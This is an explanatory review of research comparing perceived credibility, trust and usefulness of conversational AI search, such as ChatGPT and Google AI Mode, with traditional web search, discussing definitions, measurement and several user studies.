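# Perceived credibility and trust in conversational AI search and traditional web search

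## Two ways of searching, and the difference between credibility, trust and reliance

In traditional web search, a person types words into a search engine and chooses from a ranked list of links. In conversational AI search, the person asks an AI system such as ChatGPT a question in ordinary language and reads a composed answer, which may or may not come with links. Search engines now also offer something in between, an AI summary written by the search engine's own AI model and shown above the links. Google calls its version AI Overviews.

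Researchers began comparing how people rate conversational AI search and traditional web search soon after ChatGPT's release in late 2022, mostly with questionnaires. Their results are hard to combine, partly because "trust" means different things in different studies. Some researchers ask people whether they believe an answer, some ask whether they would depend on the tool, and others record what people do with the answer. Any of these may be reported as trust.

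### One question, three displays

A user who types "How often does an adult need a tetanus booster?" into a traditional search engine sees page titles, site names and a line or two of text from each page. One page the user might open is *Tetanus Vaccine Recommendations* from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which calls for a dose every 10 years for all adults. Another might be the *Tetanus* chapter of the Green Book (2025), the British government's vaccination handbook. It sets a target of at least five doses in total, with a further booster for people travelling to places without ready medical care if their last dose was more than 10 years ago. The *Tetanus* page from NHS Lothian, the health board for Edinburgh and its surroundings, states that in most cases no booster is needed after the childhood series.

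The official answers differ by country, and each is right for the people it addresses. A list of links leaves nearly all the work to the searcher, who must decide which page to open, whether the organization behind it knows about vaccines, and whether its advice applies where they live. But a searcher who opens two pages may discover that the answers differ.

Because the query is a question, an AI summary will quite likely appear too. In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) ran 55,393 trending queries through Google from a US location in March and April 2026. An AI Overview appeared for 64.7% of queries in question form and 9.5% of the rest. *Google Explains How Links Are Selected & Shown In AI Overviews* (Schwartz, 2026) quotes a Google document that describes how these summaries are made. The system retrieves ranked search results and passes snippets from them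 to the model, which may also run related searches. The model then writes a response and links to pages that support it. The user sees a short text, often with the rest folded behind a "Show more" button. The sources appear as small link icons in the text, or as cards and carousels with site names and article titles.

The sources are visible, but the system has already chosen among them and merged what they contain. If the summary reads "every 10 years", a reader in Edinburgh has little reason to suspect a problem unless they notice that the link leads to an American agency. The reader still has to decide whether to accept the text and whether to open a link to see if the page supports it. The cited page does not always do so. Xu and colleagues split the summaries they had collected into 98,020 separate claims and compared each with the pages cited for it. About 4.1% of the claims conflicted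 with the cited page, and another 7.0% had no counterpart in the text the team could retrieve. The list of results under the summary is also an incomplete guide to its sources, since 29.8% of the cited websites did not appear on the first page of results.

In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) describe a question similar to the tetanus one. In January 2024 they asked Google "how often do adults need vaccines", and the AI answer included references that they classed as hallucinated, meaning made up by the AI model. That was an early version of the feature, so the more recent audit is a better guide to how often this happens now. The example still shows that a link only indicates that a source is on offer, and readers have to open it to find out whether the source is any good.

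A chatbot answers inside a conversation. If it searches the web first, it can attach links much as a summary does. Google's AI Mode works this way, and Common Sense Media (2026), an American nonprofit that reviews technology for families, describes it as a chatbot-like interface inside Google Search that takes detailed follow-up questions. If the chatbot does not search, it composes the answer from what the model learned in training, and there may be no page to open, which leaves the chatbot's own name as the only "source" on the screen. The user can, however, add that they live in Edinburgh and had all their childhood vaccinations, and ask whether that changes the answer. This may well correct the mistake, but the user has to know that the country matters, and the correction comes from the same system that made the mistake.

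### Credibility of what?

Perceived credibility is how believable, accurate and unbiased a person judges information to be, whether or not it is true. In *Psychological Approaches to Credibility Assessment Online*, a review of two decades of work on how people judge websites, Metzger and Flanagin (2015) treat credibility as the recipient's perception. It depends mainly on how honest and knowledgeable the source seems. Two people can therefore disagree about the credibility of the same sentence about tetanus while both accurately reporting their perceptions.

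Credibility also depends on what is being judged. Metzger and Flanagin give the example of Wikipedia, where someone can judge the site as a whole, a single entry and the people who wrote that entry differently. Huschens, Briesch and colleagues (2023), in *Do You Trust ChatGPT?*, distinguish source, media and message credibility. They define message credibility, following Alyssa Appelman and S. Shyam Sundar, as "an individual's judgment of the veracity of the content of communication". In the tetanus example, the message is "every 10 years", the source is the CDC, and the tool that delivers it (the "medium" in the older vocabulary) is a search engine or a chatbot.

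In a list of links, the search tool and its sources stay fairly distinct, and few people think that Google wrote the CDC's page. Years before ChatGPT, Metzger and Flanagin noticed that when a news aggregator gathers material from many places, readers may mistake the aggregator for the source. An AI answer blurs the distinction further because the tool also writes the text. A user who rates the answer as credible might be thinking of the CDC, the chatbot, or a vague memory of a doctor saying the same thing, and researchers can't tell which from the rating alone.

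B. J. Fogg's prominence-interpretation theory of web credibility, which Metzger and Flanagin summarise, holds that a feature of a page affects its credibility only if the user notices it and gives it a meaning. A credibility cue is any such feature shown with an answer, for instance a citation or a confidence mark. The link to an American agency is a cue that could save the Edinburgh reader from a mistake, but only if they notice it and realise that British advice might differ.

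### Trust, reliance and overreliance

Trust is willingness to depend on a tool or its answers when they could be wrong. *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education* (2026) describes trust similarly, as a user's willingness to be vulnerable to what an automated system does in an uncertain situation. Both descriptions require risk. A nurse who knows the tetanus schedule by heart, for example, can find a chatbot's answer entirely credible without trusting the chatbot, because the nurse is not depending on it.

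Reliance is the behaviour of acting on an answer, such as booking the booster or deciding not to. *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (2023), a survey of experiments on ordinary and "explainable" AI, also separates trust from reliance, treating trust as an attitude that favours the decision to rely. That attitude does not guarantee reliance, and *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) points to evidence that the trust people report can differ from the trust they show in their behaviour.

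Overreliance is acting on a wrong answer when checking would have revealed the error. Someone in Edinburgh who pays for an unnecessary booster because a chatbot said they needed it has overrelied, since a short search would have found the health board's advice. Experiments tend to use a simpler measure. For example, *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (2024) records whether participants follow incorrect AI advice and whether they fail to follow correct advice. This measure is reasonable, but it doesn't show whether participants had any practical way to find the error.

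Trust is calibrated when it is higher for right answers and lower for wrong ones. A looser definition, which *To Trust or Distrust Trust Measures* (2024) takes from the engineers John Lee and Katrina See, requires only that a person's trust in a system match how trustworthy the system is. The difference matters for search because people act on answers one at a time. If a chatbot gets nine answers in ten right and a user trusts every answer at exactly 90%, the user's trust matches the chatbot's record, but the user can't tell which answers are wrong. Matching trust to average accuracy therefore protects people much less than it seems to.

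Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, object that calibration presupposes a known right answer. The tetanus question has one once someone has specified the country and the person's vaccination history, but a question like "should I change careers?" does not, so it's unclear what trust would be calibrated to. They also observe that researchers distinguish calibrated trust from appropriate reliance in theory but measure both in largely the same way, by counting how often people go along with the AI.

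### Two hard cases

A user may doubt a chatbot's answer about tetanus but use it anyway, because looking it up would be tedious and they only want to know whether to mention tetanus at their next check-up. A trekker may trust the chatbot but also read the official guidance, because they are leaving for a region days away from any hospital.

A little arithmetic shows how both can be behaving sensibly. Let *p* be how likely the user thinks the answer is to be right, *L* the loss from acting on a wrong answer, and *c* the cost of checking. If a check always reveals an error, checking is worth the effort when

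(1 − *p*) × *L* > *c*.

Suppose, using invented numbers and arbitrary units, that the doubter has *p* = 0.6, would lose 10 units if the answer were wrong, and would spend 5 units of effort checking it. The expected loss is 4, less than the effort of checking, so the doubter goes ahead without checking. The trekker has *p* = 0.95 and would spend the same effort checking, but would lose 1,000 units if the answer were wrong. The expected loss is 50, so the trekker checks. A researcher who looked only at behaviour would wrongly conclude that the doubter trusts the chatbot more.

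The doubter in the first case depends on the chatbot, but calling this trust seems to stretch the word too far, even if trust is defined as willingness to depend on a tool. The doubter is willing because checking the answer takes too much effort, not because they have confidence in the chatbot. *Twenty-Four Years of Empirical Research on Trust in AI* (Benk, Kerstan and colleagues, 2023) allows for "reliance without trust", where a person relies on a system with little or no trust in it. An experiment could distinguish the doubter from a user who trusts the chatbot by making answers easier to check. If the effort fell from 5 to 3, for example through a link straight to the right paragraph, the doubter would start checking, while a user who put the odds of a correct answer at 95% and had just as little to lose still wouldn't.

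The trekker may also have checked simply because they have a rule of confirming anything medical with an official source, in which case the check is no evidence about how much they trust the chatbot. Benk and Sokol point out that deferring to an AI system is only one of several strategies people have for dealing with uncertainty, and that people often pick a strategy before the particular question comes up. Most searches have much lower stakes. Metzger and Flanagin report that people put more effort into verifying factual information than entertainment, but that internet users overall say they verify what they find only "rarely" to "occasionally".

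### Useful, easy, pleasant and still not trusted

Studies of search tools often ask about three further attitudes from the technology acceptance model, which Fred Davis developed in the 1980s to predict whether people would adopt new software at work. Perceived usefulness is how much a person thinks a tool helps them do a task. Perceived ease of use is how little effort they think using the tool takes. In the model, both make people more inclined to use a tool. Ease of use also increases perceived usefulness, because people can put the effort they save into the task. Davis and two colleagues later added perceived enjoyment, which is how pleasant a person finds using the tool, apart from its results.

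None of the three ratings measures whether the answer is true. A chatbot can condense pages of vaccination guidance into two plain sentences, answer a follow-up question, and be pleasant to use. A user could give it top marks on all three and still be unwilling to skip a booster on its advice. This is partly because the user notices the saved effort at once but may discover an error much later or never. The ratings will still probably move together to some degree, since a user who discovers that an answer was meant for another country will probably find the tool both less useful and less trustworthy. Later researchers in e-commerce and technology acceptance studied trust as a separate attitude, which makes sense if the original questions did not capture it.

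### How studies put numbers on these attitudes

Researchers usually measure perceived credibility and trust with agreement scales. Participants mark how far they agree with a statement, commonly from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 7 ("strongly agree"), with 4 as neutral. A composite rating is the average of several items meant to measure one attitude. Li and Aral, for instance, had participants judge whether a response was accurate, believable, biased, complete and trustworthy. Suppose a participant marks these 6, 6, 3, 4 and 5. Agreeing that a response is biased counts against it, so researchers reverse that score before averaging (8 − 3 = 5). The composite is then (6 + 6 + 5 + 4 + 5) / 5 = 5.2.

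Averaging reduces the effect of any one item's quirks, provided the items belong together. Researchers check this with a statistic called Cronbach's alpha, which rises towards 1 as the answers to the items become more closely correlated. Li and Aral report values above 0.87. But a high alpha doesn't show what the items measure. Li and Aral call their composite "trust", but all five statements are about the response, and they took the scale from research on message credibility. By the definitions above, the composite measures perceived credibility, and only indirectly measures willingness to depend on the tool.

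Their experiment, with 4,927 American adults, also illustrates the two basic ways of making a comparison. In a between-subjects design, different people see different versions. One group of 814 read answers labelled as AI-generated, while another group of 842 read the same text laid out as an ordinary Google search snippet, along with a statement that AI had not created it. Because chance alone decided who went into which group, a difference in average ratings larger than chance would produce points to the label and the layout. (The second group saw a single boxed passage and not a list of links, so the comparison is narrower than "AI against traditional search" suggests.)

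In a within-subjects design, the same person sees more than one version. Li and Aral had participants in one group rate nine answers, and for most of these answers they randomly varied whether all the links were valid or one was broken or made up. The researchers could then compare ratings from the same person, which removes differences between generous and strict raters. The usual drawback is that participants who see several versions may guess what is being tested, or let one version influence how they judge the next.

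### How common AI answers in search have become

Most Americans now see AI answers when they search, whether or not they look for them. *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results* (Eddy, 2026) reports that 77% of US adults in a Pew Research Center survey of 24–30 August 2026 said they come across AI summaries in search results at least sometimes. 59% said they see them often or extremely often, up from 45% in 2025. Eddy cautions that the summaries may have become more common, people may be noticing them more, or both. Another 9% weren't sure how often they see them. Respondents can only report the summaries they recognise, and Xu and colleagues point out that many users may not realise a machine wrote the text they are reading.

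Fewer people say they read the summaries than say they see them. Pew Research Center's *A majority of Americans say they read AI summaries* (2026) reports that in a February survey, 60% of adults said they ever read them and 30% said they don't. Fewer people use chatbots, 49% of US adults according to Tech Newsday's *Americans are using AI chatbots more than ever, but most remain skeptical* (2026), which reports on another Pew survey. Those users chose to open a chatbot, whereas Google puts its summary above the links whether or not the searcher asks for it, so the jump from 45% to 59% is evidence of exposure, not trust.

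## Usefulness, ease of use and enjoyment

After completing a few search tasks set by researchers, people usually rate conversational AI search as more useful and more enjoyable than traditional web search. But in two field experiments in 2026, people who had to use Google's AI Mode for their everyday Google searches were less satisfied than people who kept using ordinary Google. Much of the difference is probably due to who chooses the tasks and whether the AI tool saves work on them.

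### ChatGPT and Google in 2023

*ChatGPT vs. Google* (Xu, Feng and Chen, 2023) describes an early experiment that researchers still cite. The chatbot used GPT-3.5, which is now several generations old and answered from its training without searching the web. The performance scores are therefore out of date, but the questionnaire is still a good example of what such ratings measure and miss.

The team recruited 112 people in the United States through Prolific, an online platform for study participants, and kept the 95 who gave valid responses. Chance assigned 48 of them to a copy of ChatGPT and 47 to a copy of Google Search that fetched real Google results, up to ten to a page. Participants could use only the tool they were given, and the instructions told them not to answer from their own knowledge. They had three tasks:

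- name the first woman to travel in space and her age at the time (Valentina Tereshkova, 26)
- list five websites, with links, for booking a flight between Phoenix and Cincinnati
- fact-check three statements from a news article about the 2009 Copenhagen climate summit.

The chatbot group reported spending 11.35 minutes on the tasks in total, and the Google group 18.75 minutes. Server logs, which leave out most of the time people spent writing up their answers, show a wider relative gap, 5.79 minutes against 14.95. Average scores out of 10 were almost the same, 8.55 for the chatbot and 8.77 for Google.

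The results differed widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. Everyone in the chatbot group got the astronaut question right, while the Google group averaged 8.19. The top Google result contained the answer but also mentioned other names, and some participants copied the wrong one. In the fact-checking task, the chatbot group scored 5.83 and the Google group 8.37. One statement gave the dates of the summit as 7 to 15 December, although the summit ended on the 18th. When the researchers asked the chatbot whether this statement was true, it confirmed the wrong dates, but it gave the right ones when they asked when the summit took place. In the chatbot group, 70.8% of participants marked the statement as true.

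On the flight task, both groups scored nearly full marks (9.81 and 9.74) when any flight-booking site counted. But most of the chatbot group's links led only to homepages. Counting only links that led to flights between the two cities lowered the scores to 5.00 for the chatbot and 8.88 for Google. With these stricter scores, the three-task averages are 6.94 and 8.48, so the overall tie depends on marking the flight task leniently.

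After the tasks, participants filled in a questionnaire with 7-point agreement scales:

| Composite rating | Chatbot | Google | Significant at the 5% level? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived usefulness | 6.19 | 5.30 | Yes |
| Perceived enjoyment | 5.87 | 4.74 | Yes |
| Satisfaction | 6.06 | 5.27 | Yes |
| "Information quality" | 5.90 | 4.62 | Yes |
| Perceived ease of use | 6.00 | 5.57 | No |
| Trust | 5.38 | 5.30 | No |

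The wording of the items explains some of this. One of the three usefulness statements was that the tool "enabled me to accomplish the tasks quickly", and people who finished seven minutes sooner would naturally agree more strongly with it, whatever they thought of the answers. The enjoyment items asked whether the tool was enjoyable, fun and interesting. ChatGPT had been public for well under a year, so some of the interest may have come from its novelty.

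The researchers also checked whether participants had noticed which kind of tool they were using. Higher scores meant that the tool seemed conversational and unlike a traditional search engine. The chatbot group averaged 5.61, but the Google group unexpectedly also averaged above the neutral point of 4, at 4.64. The copy of Google may have felt unfamiliar, or some participants may have answered carelessly. Either would be a reason not to read too much into small differences in the other ratings.

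Xu, Feng and Chen revised the paper in December 2023 to cover two experiments. The revised abstract reports the same pattern for time, overall performance and fact-checking, but gives no figures and no longer mentions the ratings. It adds that people who could use both tools got results between those of the two single-tool groups, and that they often picked whichever tool suited the task.

### What the "information quality" score measured

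The chatbot's biggest win was on "information quality", which sounds a lot like perceived credibility. The composite came from three complaints:

- "I see a lot of not good or useless information in the responses."
- "There is just too much information in the responses."
- "What I am looking for during the search does not seem to be available."

The researchers reversed the scores, so a high rating means participants disagreed with the complaints. Google's 4.62 corresponds to an average agreement of 3.38, a little below neutral, and the chatbot's 5.90 to 2.10. Neither group found its tool especially cluttered, but the chatbot group agreed less with the complaints.

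None of the items measures whether the information was accurate, believable or unbiased. "Not good" could cover errors, but only those the participant noticed. Someone who accepted the wrong dates for the Copenhagen summit had received a short, relevant answer and had no reason to agree with any of the three complaints, but a page of ten search results nearly always contains things the searcher doesn't need. The score is better read as a rating of how tidy the response was. The group that gave the higher rating also did worse at fact-checking, which would be strange if the rating tracked accuracy.

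One of the trust items was "I fully rely on the answers from the provided tool in completing the tasks", but the instructions told participants not to use any other source, including their own knowledge. Agreeing with the statement might only mean that a participant had followed the instructions, which could be part of why the two trust scores were so close. The experiment does not show that people trusted the chatbot more, although *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) cites it as if it did.

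### Later comparisons with set tasks

A chatbot that searches the web and cites its sources is a fairer match for a search engine. *How Users Interact with Generative Information Retrieval Systems* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compared Bing Chat, which worked this way, with ordinary Bing search. Participants did three types of task while the researchers recorded behaviour such as clicks and reworded queries, and asked about satisfaction, credibility and success. Bing Chat took less effort and gave participants a better experience, and they found it no less credible than Bing search.

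Yazan and colleagues report in their review of this work that participants used both tools across 24 tasks and were significantly more satisfied with Bing Chat. Participants also felt more successful with it, although they did not perform any better. This mismatch is more telling than higher satisfaction alone. People can reasonably be more satisfied with a tool that gets them the same result in fewer clicks, but feeling successful is a judgment about the result, which had not improved.

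Other comparisons mostly found similar user experiences. *From Search to Dialogue* describes a randomized online experiment in which 120 people used both ChatGPT and Google for everyday learning tasks. They reported a better experience and more satisfaction with their learning when they used ChatGPT. Yazan and colleagues summarize an experiment by Kaiser and colleagues in which people used either ChatGPT or Google to choose the best of several options. The ChatGPT users visited fewer outside websites and did no worse on the task.

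The evidence from school students is more limited. In *Investigating Conversational Agents to Support Secondary School Students Learning CSP* (2026), 44% of students picked ChatGPT as the easiest tool to use and 36% picked Google, while 42% picked ChatGPT as the most enjoyable and 29% picked Google. But there were only 45 students, so the gaps are about four and six people. Each student also used a third assistant, Aida, and either ChatGPT or Google, so no student tried both ChatGPT and Google during the study.

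### Why ease of use may show little difference

Xu, Feng and Chen suggest that ease of use didn't differ significantly in their experiment because people already knew Google and the tasks were not very hard. Both reasons are plausible. The chatbot group rated their previous experience with search engines at 4.98 on average and their experience with ChatGPT at 2.83. One ease-of-use item was about feeling "skillful" with the tool, and someone who has used Google for years is likely to feel that way even if their searches are slow. Both groups used fewer than two queries on average for the flight task. With simple tasks and ease-of-use ratings already at 5.57 and 6.00 out of 7, there wasn't much room for a large gap.

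There may also have been a difference in ease of use that the experiment was too small to establish. The observed difference of 0.43 points narrowly missed statistical significance at the 5% level. A rough calculation from the published test statistic gives a 95% confidence interval from about zero to almost 0.9 points, and the upper end is as large as the difference in usefulness. The result therefore does not show that the two kinds of search were equally easy to use.

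"Easy to use" can also mean two things, and the questionnaire items mixed them. Some covered operating the tool, and others covered getting the tasks done with it. Google's search box is very easy to operate, but the searcher then has to open pages, compare them and put an answer together. Chatbot users avoid much of that reading but have to write more. In the 2023 experiment, the chatbot group's queries were about three times as long as the Google group's. These differences may partly cancel out in a single rating, even for people who strongly prefer one kind of effort.

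### Why saved effort can feel like quality

People who use both kinds of tool describe traditional search as more work. In *Evolving Paradigms in Task-Based Search and Learning* (2025), which compared Bing with Bing Copilot, one participant said that with Bing "I need to open each link, select and synthesize useful points". Another felt tired after looking for just an overview or one aspect of a topic. Several noticed that Copilot's answers gave more information in less text. Participants also looked at fewer documents with Copilot.

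Being spared this work could lead people to rate the information more highly. A person who searches through links comes across irrelevant pages, repetition and contradictions before finding what they need, and all of these affect their impression of the search. Someone reading an AI system's answer sees only the material the system selected. Xu, Feng and Chen similarly suggest that the Google users in their study rated information quality lower because they had to put more effort into finding relevant information.

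The timing of the questionnaire probably contributes too. In the 2023 experiment, participants rated the tool right after the tasks, and the researchers marked the answers later. Participants knew how long the tasks had taken and how smoothly they had gone, but not whether their answers were right. When people have no score, a smooth search may well be their best evidence that they succeeded. That would fit the Bing Chat result, where people felt more successful without performing better.

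### A chat tool that took more effort

If saved effort explains a good part of the high ratings, a chat tool that takes more effort than the alternative should get lower ones. Allu and Kagan (2026) provide such a case in *Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?* They asked 362 residents of New York and New Jersey to search a catalogue of roughly 4,000 live events in New York City and choose the one that appealed to them most. One group used the drop-down menus and simple search box common on ticket websites, another could only chat with an AI system, and a third had both. All three tools searched the same catalogue, and in simulated queries they returned consistent listings more than 95% of the time.

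The chat-only group spent an average of 3.57 minutes searching, compared with 2.75 for the menu group and 2.91 for people who had both. They were also less satisfied with the search itself and with the event they chose, which they rated 5.32 out of 7, compared with 5.88 in the menu group and 6.04 among people who had both. Having both tools was neither better nor worse than having menus alone on any of the main measures.

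Allu and Kagan trace the poor result to two problems. Chat users had no menu showing what the catalogue contained, so they had to guess, and often searched too narrowly or asked for kinds of event that weren't on offer. The effort of writing prompts and waiting for replies also left them with less patience for the results, so they tended to pick something near the top of the list. Allu and Kagan call this "prompting fatigue". These problems mainly affected people who were browsing. Those who already had a particular artist, venue or team in mind did as well with chat as with menus.

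The researchers randomly gave chat users GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-5.2 or GPT-5.4, and the choice of model made no detectable difference to any outcome. This was a narrow test because all three models received the same list of events and only wrote the accompanying text. It shows that better wording didn't make up for the interface's shortcomings. A model that asked good questions about what someone enjoys, or ran its own searches, might have done better.

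The lower ratings may reflect worse choices as well as effort. Participants chose between a ticket to their event and various amounts of cash, and one person in 20 received what they had chosen. By this measure, the chat-only group valued their events at $24.97 on average, the menu group at $27.93 and the group with both at $30.44. Only the difference between chat alone and both tools was statistically significant, but it suggests that some chat users chose worse events. The result applies most directly to shopping and browsing, because picking a night out is a matter of taste and menus for filtering events differ from a page of web links.

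### When AI Mode replaces ordinary Google

One of the two field experiments on everyday searching, *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (Agarwal and Sen, 2026), recruited 1,065 Americans who mainly used Google and the Chrome browser. They installed a browser extension for two weeks in January and February 2026. The extension left Google unchanged, including AI Overviews, for 396 people. For another 374, it removed the AI Overviews and moved the other results up to fill the space. For the remaining 295, it redirected every search to AI Mode.

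At the end, participants rated their experience on 5-point scales. On average, people with ordinary Google rated ease of finding information at 4.1, compared with 2.9 in the AI Mode group. Satisfaction was 4.0 compared with 2.9, and information quality was 4.0 compared with 3.2. Many people in the AI Mode group had already dropped out, and some had installed other extensions that forced Google to show plain web results. Agarwal and Sen left these people out of the ratings and treat the AI Mode results as exploratory. The dropouts probably liked AI Mode less than those who stayed, so its real averages may be even lower.

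Wang, Gleason and colleagues found much the same in *AI in Search Reduces Publisher Referrals Without Improving User Experience*, a field experiment with 1,100 people from August 2026. One group used only AI Mode for a week, according to Dobler (2026) in *Studie*, an article in the German web magazine Dr. Web. Lazuk (2026) summarises the results for search marketers in *Examining New Research*. AI Mode lowered ratings of usefulness, satisfaction, relevance and trust, and people felt less in control of their searches. Users complained that they saw fewer and less varied sources and had trouble reaching specific websites. The share of people who used a competing search engine rose by 11.2 percentage points.

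The range of searches probably explains much of why people prefer chat in one kind of experiment and dislike it in the other. Researchers tend to set questions that have an answer, which a chatbot is built to provide. Everyday searching also includes tasks such as getting to a bank's login page or finding a half-remembered article, and a paragraph about the bank doesn't help someone who wants to log in. The complaint about reaching specific websites is consistent with this explanation.

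Lack of choice probably matters as well. Outside an experiment, people can open a chatbot for one question and use a search engine for the next, much as participants with both tools did in the revised version of the 2023 study. The AI Mode groups couldn't do this on Google, and some of their irritation may have come from losing a familiar tool. The field experiments are therefore weak evidence of how people who choose AI Mode feel about it. A useful follow-up would let people switch freely between AI Mode and traditional search.

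It has also become harder for chat to outperform Google. In 2023, the Google group saw a bare list of results from a copy of the search page. In 2026, people with ordinary Google got an AI Overview on about 42% of their searches, which gave them much of the convenience of an AI answer with the links still underneath.

But Agarwal and Sen found that the AI Overviews themselves made no measurable difference to ratings of ease, satisfaction or quality. In each group, with and without the Overviews, more than 95% of people either noticed no change to Google or weren't sure. Removing the Overviews created some extra work, raising the average number of clicks to outside websites from 0.38 to 0.61 on searches where one would have appeared. So saving effort does not always make people rate a search tool more highly. The saving here was about a quarter of a click per search, which may be too little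 to notice, whereas the chatbot users in 2023 finished their tasks more than seven minutes sooner.

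## Trust in the tool and trust in the information it returns

In the 2023 comparison of ChatGPT and Google, people trusted the two about equally, but each participant had used only one, so no one compared them directly. Among people who have used both, an early lab study found more trust in ChatGPT, while larger surveys mostly found no difference or more trust in search engines. These results seem to differ partly because participants sometimes rated the tool and sometimes rated an answer they had just read.

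### A lab study that favoured ChatGPT

In *Trusting the Search*, Sun, Ma and colleagues (2024) asked 21 people to look up health questions with both ChatGPT and Google. Fifteen were aged 18 to 24, and all but one had a university degree. All 21 frequently used search engines, and 15 frequently used chatbots. ChatGPT ran a July 2023 version of GPT-4 that could not browse the web.

Each person did three tasks with one tool and three different tasks with the other, and the researchers varied which tool came first. The questions came from a Yahoo forum. One task was about general facts ("What diseases are airborne?"), one about treatment ("How can I lower my heart rate?") and one about symptoms. Participants could search and ask follow-up questions until they were satisfied with what they found.

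After every task, they rated the information on 11 items, such as "The information appears to be objective." This is a measure of perceived credibility. After finishing with a tool, they rated the tool itself on 15 items, which covered usability and satisfaction as well as whether it "provides truthful information". A single further item asked whether they intended to use the tool for health questions. All the ratings ran from 1 to 5:

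| Average rating | ChatGPT | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the information | 4.05 | 3.77 |
| Trust in the tool | 3.58 | 3.31 |
| Intention to use it for health questions | 3.52 | 3.57 |

Both differences in trust were statistically significant (p = .017 for the information and .02 for the tool), but they were little more than a quarter of a point. The type of question made no detectable difference. Participants were no keener to use ChatGPT than Google for health questions, despite trusting it more. The researchers didn't check the answers for accuracy, so the results don't show whether ChatGPT deserved its higher ratings.

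In interviews afterwards, participants praised ChatGPT for well-structured answers and for handling long, vague descriptions of a problem. One described typing a whole paragraph about a sore foot and added that "Google would never understand that". Ten of the 21 participants complained about commercial content on Google. But 19 expressed high trust in particular sources, such as Britain's National Health Service website or Google Scholar, so participants' ratings of Google's information may have depended heavily on which pages they opened.

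Participants also had reasons to be wary of ChatGPT. Many disliked the lack of references, and one had looked up the identification numbers of academic papers it had cited and found that all were wrong. Another saw ChatGPT as a way to get "a sense of direction" before continuing on Google. That may be why higher trust didn't make people more inclined to use ChatGPT.

### Why the two kinds of trust were linked only for Google

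People who rated the information they found through Google highly also tended to rate Google itself highly. The correlation was .61 (p = .003), where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. For ChatGPT it was .28, which was not statistically significant (p = .21). The weaker correlation for ChatGPT is surprising because ChatGPT writes its own answers, while Google mostly points to pages by other people.

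Sun and colleagues suggest that people have built up a relationship with Google over many years but haven't yet done so with ChatGPT. Someone with no settled opinion of ChatGPT might fall back on their attitude to technology in general. The data give this some support, since participants' general tendency to trust technology correlated more strongly with their trust in ChatGPT's information (.49) than in Google's (.29). With only 21 participants, however, the two correlations are too close to show a real difference.

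People may also have based the two ratings on different evidence. They could have judged an answer by how clear and sensible it was, but judged ChatGPT partly by news stories and their own bad experiences. The participant who had caught it inventing references could have found its explanation of dry eyes convincing and still distrusted ChatGPT.

The simplest explanation is that the correlations do not really differ. A significant result for one tool and a non-significant result for the other do not show that the tools differ, and the study did not test the difference between the two correlations. A rough calculation gives 95% confidence intervals of .24 to .83 for Google and −.17 to .64 for ChatGPT, which overlap a great deal. If the two sets of ratings are treated as coming from separate groups, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about one time in five.

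The measurements were also noisy. Cronbach's alpha was .95 for the information scale but only .62 for the tool scale, so the 15 items about the tool weren't very consistent with one another. With these alphas, even a perfect relationship between the two kinds of trust would produce a correlation of only about .77. This would affect both tools equally unless the items were less consistent for ChatGPT than for Google, which can't be checked because the paper reports one alpha per scale for both tools. Ratings of ChatGPT's information also varied less than ratings of Google's, which tends to lower a correlation, but correcting for this raises ChatGPT's correlation only from .28 to about .37.

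A larger study could test whether the correlation really differs between the tools. If the true correlations are .61 and .28, the study would need roughly 90 people per tool to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If it found a difference, researchers could then compare new ChatGPT users with people who have used it for years. If familiarity explains the difference, the correlation should be stronger among the experienced users.

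Researchers could test whether people judge answers and tools on different evidence. Participants would rate a chatbot and one of its answers, learn that the chatbot had got a similar question wrong, and then rate both again. If people judge each answer on its own merits, their rating of the chatbot should fall much more than their rating of the answer.

### Gatekeeping and completeness

In *Do We Trust ChatGPT as much as Google Search and Wikipedia?*, Jung, Chen and colleagues (2024) report more scepticism from focus groups and interviews with 14 people. Not all of the participants trusted information from ChatGPT as much as information from Google or Wikipedia. A study of this size and kind can't show how common that view is, but it does show some of the reasons people give for it. Two considerations stood out, which the researchers call perceived gatekeeping and perceived information completeness.

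Perceived gatekeeping is the belief that someone has vetted the content before it reaches the reader. The idea comes from research on news, where editors decide what gets published. In Penn State News' *Q&A*, Yongnam Jung, one of the researchers, explains that participants trusted Wikipedia because anybody can edit it, so they expected somebody to correct any mistakes. They liked that Google labels sponsored results, which they saw as an attempt to be transparent. They saw no comparable sign in ChatGPT, and were sceptical of its results because they came without references.

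This section concerns perceived credibility. Google's ad labels identify who paid for a result, but they don't mean that anyone has checked the other results for accuracy. An error on Wikipedia can stay up until someone notices it.

Perceived completeness is the sense that a source has covered everything one needs to know. Participants liked the variety of Google's results, which may have given them this sense. A chatbot can also give it with a well-organized answer that seems to leave nothing out. S. Shyam Sundar, the other researcher in the interview, warns that people who ask ChatGPT a specific question often mistake a generic answer for a specific one. An example is the tetanus answer "every 10 years", which ignores differences between countries.

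Gatekeeping and completeness could also lead people to trust a chatbot and its answers to different degrees. People judge gatekeeping largely by what they know about how a tool gets its content, but they can judge completeness from the answer itself. They could therefore give a chatbot with no visible vetting a low rating but rate its answers highly because they look very thorough.

### Larger comparisons

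In February 2024, Mendel, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Laypeople’s Use of and Attitudes Toward Large Language Models and Search Engines*, surveyed 281 Americans who had used both LLMs and search engines for health questions. Nearly all had used ChatGPT and Google. The survey asked about past use and measured attitudes on 7-point scales. Trust in LLMs and trust in search engines did not differ significantly (p = .56). With 281 people rating both tools, the survey would probably have detected an effect a third as large as the one in the 21-person study, so a small sample is unlikely to explain the null result.

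The survey may overstate trust in chatbots because it excluded everyone who had chosen not to ask one about their health. Even among respondents, 62% usually turned to a search engine first and 14% to a chatbot.

Mendel and colleagues suggest that two aspects of trust cancelled each other out. Participants rated search engines as more useful, which may have made search engines seem more competent. But they rated chatbots as less biased and less beneficial to advertisers, which may have made chatbots seem more likely to act in the user's interests. The chatbot ratings fit the complaints about commercial content in the earlier interviews. The survey did not measure the two aspects separately, so this explanation is a guess.

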